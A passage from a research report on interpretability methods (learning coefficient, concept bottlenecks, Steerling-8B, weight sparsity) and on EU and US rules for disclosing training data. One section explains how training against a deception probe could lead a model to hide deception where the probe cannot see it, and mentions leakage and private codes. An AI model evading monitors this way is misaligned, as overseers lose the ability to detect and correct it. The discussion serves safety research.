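Shared latents also take many parameters. The dictionaries in *Learning to Read Out* had up to 24,576 latents and could reconstruct both early and late checkpoints with only a few active. If each of 32 checkpoints had its own full encoder and decoder, the largest dictionary would need about 1.2 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the model.

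### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can also look for changes in a model without choosing a behaviour or training a dictionary. One way is to track the local learning coefficient (LLC), a single number that measures how tightly the data constrain the model's parameters. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

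Suppose training has reached parameters w* with the lowest loss in their neighbourhood. The nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum fill some volume of parameter space. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

With one parameter and an excess loss of w², the allowed values run from −√ε to √ε. Their range is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the range is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4, because the loss is flatter near the minimum. Both losses are zero only at w = 0, so knowing the best parameters isn't enough to find λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes this point with a similar comparison. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If two parameters u and v affect the loss only through their sum, with a loss of (u + v)²,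 together they contribute 1/2 instead of 1.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain why this could be useful in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A network that memorises its training data needs a larger share of its weights than one that has a general solution. The two may have the same loss but different LLCs. Changes in the LLC have also coincided with stages of learning in small language models.

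Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ with the formula

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*))

A program starts at w* and takes many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise. E[L(w)] is the average loss at the points the program visits, and nβ controls how strongly it favours low loss. If the excess loss is ½μw², where μ is the curvature, the visited values of w have a variance of 1/(nβμ). The average excess loss is therefore ½μ/(nβμ) = 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, which is the correct answer for any curvature.

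In practice, the program also needs a pull of strength γ towards w* so that it doesn't wander off. This changes the result in the example to

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

A weak pull leaves it close to 1/2, but a strong one reduces it towards zero. The estimate therefore depends partly on the settings.

The only published figure for the compute needed to estimate the LLC during training is for small models. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports about one hour on one of Google's TPU chips per training run, using eight sequences of 4,000 steps for each estimate. With the same settings, estimating the LLC of all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model would take 4.9 million steps, about 34 times as many as training did. Shorter sequences, smaller batches or fewer checkpoints would reduce the compute needed, but may make the estimates less reliable.

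### Does the estimate measure what it should?

The largest published test of the LLC appears to be by Urdshals and colleagues, on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The true LLC of these models is unknown, so they compared their estimates with how far they could compress each model by rounding its parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, a model with d parameters and an LLC of λ needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter to keep the increase in loss below ε, so models with a higher LLC should be harder to compress.

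Over a large part of training, the relation between the LLC and the difficulty of compression was nearly a straight line, with an R² of 0.98. However, both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily together can fit a line well. The researchers also left some checkpoints out of the fit, and warn that their LLC estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values. Researchers can check estimates exactly only on simpler networks whose LLC they can calculate. *From Global to Local* (2025) checks them on networks without nonlinear steps, with up to about 100 million parameters, and finds that estimation methods with adaptive step sizes work best.

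Ji and colleagues found the more basic problem that, with standard settings, the sampling program moved Pythia-1B's weights by several times their typical size. The model then no longer made the same predictions. When they pulled the weights back toward their original values strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate mainly reflected the pull. They therefore sampled only weight values that hardly changed the predictions, and varied one component of the model at a time.

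Near the trained parameters, the estimate depended almost entirely on ordinary curvature. Ji and colleagues tested whether a component's total curvature changed when its effect on bracket matching did, measuring that effect by removing the component. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the typical correlation was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the effect of a typical component instead of its own. Curvature therefore seems better at showing when the model as a whole is changing than which component is responsible.

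It also failed to detect components that back one another up. Removing all eight attention heads in the first layer did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately. The heads' combined curvature tracked the effects of the single removals (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

These results have some bearing on Søgaard's question. The curvature of different components rose and fell in similar ways, with a typical correlation of 0.91 between any two, so a few shared trends could summarise much of how curvature changed during training. The effects of removing components had a correlation of only 0.47, so a summary of what each component does would have to be longer.

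Related sampling can be useful even if its theoretical meaning is uncertain. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. The model preferred long and heavily formatted answers. They sampled parameters near the trained ones to estimate how each of 74,508 training examples affected this preference, then reweighted the examples and retrained the model.

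Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test cases where the worse answer had the more elaborate style and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer had it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. As a side effect, accuracy dropped sharply on safety questions where answering was the right response. Because each weight belonged to a known example, the researchers could trace most of this drop to a small group of training pairs and confirm the cause by experiment.

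### Fully open models

Most of these studies depend on fully open models, whose developers release the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 for such studies. They have up to 12 billion parameters and were only pretrained.

More recent projects also cover post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints available for OLMo 3. Two series of post-training checkpoints start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, one trained for explicit reasoning and one for conversation. A third comes from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so researchers can study its effects separately from those of other post-training stages.

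Apertus is a Swiss project with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The first report, *Apertus* (2025), breaks down nearly 4.2 million post-training examples by source, listing even a set of 226 questions and answers about a Swiss charter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a successor for which the developers released all the training datasets, the training and evaluation code, and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the models.

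*Olmo 3* (2025) gives training speeds of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,960 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At these speeds, training on a trillion tokens takes about 36,000 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 142,000 for the larger. The next table uses the larger model's speed and a price of $2 per GPU-hour to estimate the cost of pretraining the largest model in each family. For comparison, it includes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a frontier model.

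| Model | Approximate pretraining tokens | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | $32,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.7 million |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $9.3 million |
| Example frontier run | – | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $740 million |

These estimates leave out salaries, failed runs, smaller experiments and post-training. By this measure, the frontier run uses about 80 times as much compute as Apertus and over 400 times as much as OLMo 3. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, since better data and methods let newer models do more with the same compute.

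Keeping checkpoints adds very little to these costs. Storing 150 full checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B would take about 58 TB of disk space, which costs about $1,200 at the price assumed earlier. OLMo 3's software can write them while training continues, so the GPUs don't have to wait. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to keep a detailed history of it, so storage costs are not the reason if outsiders don't have one.

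### Do the findings apply to frontier models?

Broad patterns seem to transfer between models and training runs better than specific ones. Wang and colleagues found that the example weights they had calculated on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but helped less with a Llama model. Similarly, in the earlier attribution studies, the effects of whole types of data were stable between runs, but the rankings of individual blocks of text were not.

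Other results are less encouraging. Grosse and colleagues found that the kind of passage with the most influence changed with the size of the model. A result may not even apply to other inputs to the same model. When Ji and colleagues tested the finished Pythia-1B on artificial strings, LLC estimates ranked its components in a similar order to removing them (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation fell to 0.16 when they used brackets from natural text instead.

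Small models may also lack the abilities that people most want to understand. At the end of training, Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket first only 59.5% of the time, although most of its errors were opening brackets that would also have been valid. Studying its checkpoints could not show how a model learns to plan a long task or recognise a safety test.

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison even harder. *Represented but misread* compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, and follows OLMo and Apertus models through each stage. It concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. If that is also true of larger models, a probe trained on a base model might still detect a feature after reinforcement learning, but researchers would have to retest how the model uses it.

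OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 go through reinforcement learning at different points in post-training, so researchers can check whether a change depends on the order of the stages. Leading companies don't publish their intermediate checkpoints or most of their environments, so outside researchers can't check whether frontier models change in the same way. The companies could find out by saving checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning and repeating the open-model studies on them.

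## Training models to be readable from the start

Better records help researchers study an opaque model's training, but developers can also train a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that they should do this for high-stakes decisions such as parole.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. A simpler model that always matched the opaque one would make the opaque one unnecessary. If the simpler model matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

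An explanation that correctly predicts a model's output can still give the wrong reason for it. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS. This model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so the imitation could have used race as a substitute for them.

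COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. Rudin describes an alternative with three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, which a program called CORELS found in the data. The rules predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, and a judge can check them in seconds.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. Her claim is strongest for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age). *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around tasks such as online advertising, where an occasional error does little harm.

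### Many good models for the same data

Rudin restated her case in an August 2026 interview, Scallan's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). She first tried an opaque model to find weak points in New York's power grid, but its suggestions made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the grid's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data. After they corrected the problems, the simple models became much more accurate than the opaque ones.

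Her explanation for such results uses the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit a dataset almost equally well. If L(f) is the loss of model f, the set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. When the set is large, it often includes a simple model, or one that meets some other requirement, such as fairness. A variable that seems essential in one good model may also be unimportant in another, so studying a single model can be misleading.

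Noisy data tend to enlarge the set of models that predict about equally well. Suppose a complex model predicts arrests correctly 70% of the time and a simple one 69% of the time. On a sample of 1,000 people, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference may well be due to chance. Rudin and her collaborators have proved several results showing that, under general conditions, simple models can match complex ones when the data are noisy.

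This argument is much weaker for language models. Text is noisy too, because many words could come next, but developers train on trillions of tokens, enough to detect tiny differences between models. A short rule can also use the columns of a table because each has its own meaning, whereas a single token means little without its context. As Lillicrap and Kording argued about recognising objects, some tasks depend on thousands of facts that don't follow from any rule. It is therefore very unlikely that three rules could replace a chatbot.

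The idea of a Rashomon set is still useful, because networks can perform equally well while differing greatly inside. Some may be easier to read, and developers can try to steer training towards those. Rudin thinks some forms of interpretability can be built into image classifiers without losing accuracy.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has to make its prediction from a list of concepts that people named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. It has two parts:

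ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first network, g, turns the x-ray x into scores for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second, f, sees only these scores and predicts the severity. For training, the researchers needed x-rays on which radiologists had recorded both the concepts and the severity. They could train both networks together by minimising

error in ŷ + λ × error in ĉ

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. They also trained the parts separately. In the "independent" version, f learned from the radiologists' concept values, and in the "sequential" version it learned from g's predictions.

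A user can correct a concept's score and see how the prediction changes. Suppose f computes severity as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.8 × spurs, and g scores narrowing at 2 and spurs at 1. The predicted severity is 1.8. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image, she can set that score to 0, and the prediction falls to 1.0.

Koh and colleagues also built a model that identified 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared both models with ordinary networks:

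| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on x-rays, where doctors already use the same concepts to assign the grade, but on birds it raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. However, the bottleneck models identified the concepts more accurately than linear probes on an ordinary network did. They got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, against 9% for the probes.

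The researchers tested interventions by replacing some of the model's concept scores with the correct values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections made one jointly trained model's predictions worse, apparently because its second part had learned to rely on something in the scores other than the named concepts.

### When concepts carry hidden information

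This problem is called leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses it using a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even from only two concepts. Suppose these are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and all ten digits are equally common. Given correct yes-or-no values for both concepts, the model can classify 4s and 5s correctly but has to guess for the rest, so it is right 60% of the time.

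The model can do better if it uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so its "is a 4" score might be 0.03, while a 1 gets 0.0001. The second part of the model can learn that 0.03 usually means an odd digit, but a person reading the score sees only that the digit is probably not a 4.

Yes-or-no concepts limit leakage but may not eliminate it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the images. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, which a model could use to encode other information about an image.

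Yes-or-no concepts can reduce accuracy. In tests reported in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with such concepts started out far less accurate than the alternatives and improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts. To address this, the paper penalizes the information that concepts carry during training. Models trained this way became steadily more accurate with each group of corrections.

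Researchers can look for leakage by entering wrong concept values as well as right ones. If a model gets its information by another route, the wrong values should harm its performance very little. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose internal evidence for each concept was better organised improved more with correct values and worsened more with incorrect ones.

### Steerling-8B

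The largest language model built on this idea appears to be Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs announced its release in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*) and says it was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

To get concepts that could describe ordinary text, the company used software to extract tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labeled about 11 billion passages with these concepts. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and can write several tokens at once.

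Before scoring the possible tokens, Steerling rewrites its final activations, h, as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a combination of directions for the named concepts, u is a combination of directions that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the top concepts for part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

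This is more exact than an attribution graph but covers much less of the model. The concepts come after the last transformer layer, so the sum doesn't explain how the earlier layers determined that risk was relevant. Guide Labs says it does not claim the whole model is understandable.

Many of the concepts also have no name. Each token's score can draw on up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. Together they account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but the named ones alone may account for much less. The names are imperfect. When people rated words typical of 100 sampled concepts, they recognised a theme in 55% of the ratings and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

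### What the concepts cost Steerling

On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, with individual averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was larger on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Steerling scored 46.4% and OLMo 2 7B scored 63.7%. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the concepts alone.

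For a fairer comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. It concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models scale up. This is plausible, partly because the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling. But the paired runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² FLOP and has no counterpart without the layer, and a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 6,600 times as much compute as Steerling.

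In one experiment, the company tried removing the remainder ε so that the concepts would account for the entire output, but this reduced the model's ability so much that the researchers kept ε.

The concepts also worked poorly for controlling the model at first. After the main training run, the researchers added concept directions to the model's activations and scored how well the resulting text combined the concept with good writing. This method scored 1.020 out of 2, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strong the change to the activations. Further training with such changes raised the score to 1.148, about level with the earlier result for prompting.

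The main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $320,000, not counting the labelling, experiments or later training. Guide Labs released the model without its training code, so outsiders can inspect the model but can't readily repeat the training.

### Setting most weights to zero

While concept bottlenecks make one layer readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the connections throughout a language model easier to follow by removing most of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models on Python code. After each update, the training program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. It removed few weights at first and more as training went on, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

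A neuron with few connections has fewer ways to mix unrelated signals, so sparsity should discourage superposition. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. Their usual standard was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

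One circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and nine connections:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

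Keeping only this circuit preserved the behaviour, and removing only this circuit severely damaged the behaviour. Studying each of three such circuits took about one researcher-day.

A second circuit decides whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would misjudge long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a similar method.

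### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Sparse models are inefficient because GPUs are built to multiply full matrices and because the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The researchers expect to reduce this inefficiency but not to match ordinary networks. They had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

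OpenAI's researchers would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. If the same multiple applied at that scale, training one would take about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost roughly $47 million to $470 million at the prices used earlier for open models. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $74 billion to $740 billion with the same multiple. These figures are extrapolated from very small models, but they explain why the researchers don't propose to train frontier models this way.

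A plan that needs less compute is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with small "bridge" networks that translate between their activations. In a first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge to the existing model, which then became much more likely to write the other type. A similar test on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. Developers might use such a pair to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without explaining everything else the model does.

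### Interpreting one weight at a time

A small circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover all of a weight's uses. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

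They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.00, removing the weight raises it to 2.10, and restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers it to 2.02. Recovery is then 0.8, because restoring the weight reverses 0.08 of the 0.10 increase. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 0.25. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens.

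A weight passed the strictest test only if its rule held reliably on ten new samples of text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on children's stories. Only 1.5% passed in an ordinary model trained on the same stories, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore seems to make single weights easier to describe, though most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed.

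The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the rules, and stronger models wrote better rules. The four tested networks ranked in the same order each time, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single pass rate. The rules only cover conditions on nearby tokens, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

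### Interpretability as a training signal

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to increase the share of weights that pass. Guide Labs suggests rewarding models for the concepts they use to reach a decision, as well as for what they write. If this worked, a developer could correct a model that gave a good answer for a bad reason, a problem that training on answers alone might never reveal.

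The danger is that a model may learn to satisfy the tool without changing in the way the developer wants. Suppose a linear probe estimates the probability p that a model is being deceptive, using weights w on the activations x. If training adds a penalty of λp, the gradient with respect to the activations is

λp(1 − p)w

Training therefore pushes the activations in the direction −w. The model may become less deceptive, or it may represent the same deception in a direction perpendicular to w, where the probe cannot detect it. The penalty falls in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one happened.

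A LessWrong post about Guide Labs' model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, calls training on such readings "The Most Forbidden Technique". Steerling's concepts are part of the calculation that produces every token, so the post goes too far in warning that the model could look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The more realistic worry is leakage, where a concept called "sports" also carries information about something else. Guide Labs tried to prevent this by often using the correct labels in place of the model's own concept scores during training, but phased this out in the final stage.

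Leakage is evidence that training can make a reading of a model less reliable. For example, the jointly trained model got worse when researchers corrected its concepts. Natural language autoencoders also developed private codes in artificial tests. Neither case shows how serious the problem would be in a frontier model trained to avoid detection by a probe.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training. In Steerling's main run, no part of the loss directly rewarded concepts for promoting words that matched their names. A language model still rated the match 3.73 out of 5 on average, which is better evidence than a high score on something Steerling was trained to do. Later training did reward concepts for promoting typical words, so the final score of 3.77 is weaker evidence.

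Weight sparsity is less prone to this problem because the training program counts nonzero weights directly, which leaves no way to fake the count. A target based on written descriptions of the weights would bring the problem back.

| Method | Largest scale described here | What becomes readable | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule lists | Tables with meaningful columns | The whole model | No measured loss of accuracy against COMPAS, but unsuitable for raw text |
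| Concept bottlenecks for images | 36,369 x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs | The concepts behind each prediction, apart from leakage | Concept labels for training, no loss on x-rays, and 2.4–6.8 points more error on birds |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens | Each concept's contribution to a token, though many concepts have no name | Labels for 11 billion passages and an average score 6 points below models that used 2–16 times the compute |
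| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller, and 15% of nonzero weights under a strict test | 100–1,000 times the compute for equal ability |
| Training on weight descriptions | Proposal only | Possibly a larger share of the weights | Unknown compute, and descriptions that may become less reliable |

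## What developers must and do disclose about training

Most of the methods described so far require access to the model's parameters, training data or checkpoints, and many leading companies keep all three secret. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU also requires a longer technical document, which only regulators can see. Other laws in California and New York cover safety plans and require very little disclosure about training.

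| Rule | What it reveals about training | Who sees it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: public summary | Main data sources, with sizes in broad ranges | Everyone | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Architecture, methods, data, compute and energy | Regulators, on request | The same | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
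| EU AI Act: documentation for other businesses | Types and origins of the data, among other things | Companies that build on the model | The same | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of the datasets | Everyone | None in the law itself | In force, with a challenge on appeal |
| California's SB 53 | Almost nothing | Everyone sees the safety plan, and the state receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
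| New York's RAISE Act | Almost nothing | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| TRAIN Act (federal bill) | Which copyrighted works the developer used | Copyright holders with a subpoena | The court presumes that copying took place | Not law |

### What the EU reserves for regulators

The EU rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. As a rough test, the European Commission includes models that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, is just below that threshold, and OLMo 3 32B is well above it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and also requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

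The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the main disclosure duties. A developer must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to a national authority. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

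Prighter's *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain, starting with a general description that includes the model's architecture and number of parameters. The developer must then describe the training process, explain the main design choices, and state what it designed the model to optimise. It must also give the origin, number and main characteristics of the data, and explain how it selected and cleaned them. The documentation must include the training compute in FLOP, the training time, and the known or estimated energy use.

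A developer that did not measure its energy use can estimate it from the compute. At the speed its developers report, pretraining OLMo 3 32B on 6 trillion tokens took about 850,000 GPU-hours. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so the chips would have used at most about 600 megawatt-hours. Cooling and other equipment would have added to that.

None of this documentation has to be public, and regulators must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. Developers that release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters and architecture don't have to prepare the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary of training content, which matters because downloading a model's parameters doesn't reveal what it was trained on.

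### A six-page form for trillions of tokens

Developers must write the public summary on the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued in July 2025. Over 430 people and organisations had responded to a consultation on the rules, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The form has three sections. The first identifies the developer, the model, and the types and approximate amounts of training data. The second covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, websites, the developer's own users, and text or images that other models generated. In the third, the developer explains how it respected copyright holders' refusals to let their work be used and how it removed illegal content.

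According to PYMNTS, a business news site, developers must list the top 10% of the website domains they took content from, ranked by the amount taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer took text from a million domains, it would name 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 could not tell from the list whether their sites were used.

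The amounts are even less precise. For text, a developer chooses among three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Pythia 12B and OLMo 3 32B would both fall in that range, although OLMo was trained on about 20 times as much text.

Open Future, a digital rights group, had proposed a stricter template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes the Commission's template for covering every stage from pretraining to post-training, but objects that broad ranges replaced exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. The law's preamble partly explains the choice. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights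 without exposing trade secrets. Explaining a model's behaviour is not among the summary's stated purposes.

### Which companies have published a summary

Hardly any developers published summaries of their training content in the first few months of the requirement. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

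They graded the five documents with 242 questions about whether each part was clear, complete and easy to use. Apertus, the Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got 83% and 86%. Bielik, a Polish model, scored 88% for transparency, losing some points because its summary referred readers to other documents for details of its public data. It scored only 71% for usefulness, with its lowest mark in the section on scraped websites.

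Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft left whole sections out of the model's document and answered a question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft never labelled the document as the official summary. Phi-4 came out in December 2024, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

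These grades mostly measure how well a company filled in the form. Bria, an image model, scored 87% and 95%, but its developer says it used only licensed data, and the form requires relatively little detail about such data. A summary can therefore get a high grade and still give a researcher very little information.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 and estimated that another 20 were overdue, about a third of those it expected (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab.

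Some of the best-known companies were still using their own formats. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI described their training data in a paragraph of each model's documentation, too generally for anyone to compare the models. He attributes the gap between developers mainly to the later deadline for older models. That deadline can't fully explain the gap, because his examples include Claude Fable 5, a newer model that Anthropic released in 2026.

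### The Commission starts asking questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The percentage limit on fines matters most for large companies. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, a 3% limit is €300 million, 20 times the fixed limit of €15 million.

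The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this must be too late, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

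One group of requests concerned safety. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. The other group concerned copyright and training data and went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions.

More than 30 companies is probably the total for both kinds of request, although Euractiv and Mondaq both report that number for the second kind. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that it had written to more than 30 companies in all. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later gave figures of about 10 companies for safety and 20 for copyright and data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska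 chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

According to Euractiv, if a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second and fine the company if it ignores that one too. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model can report its developer.

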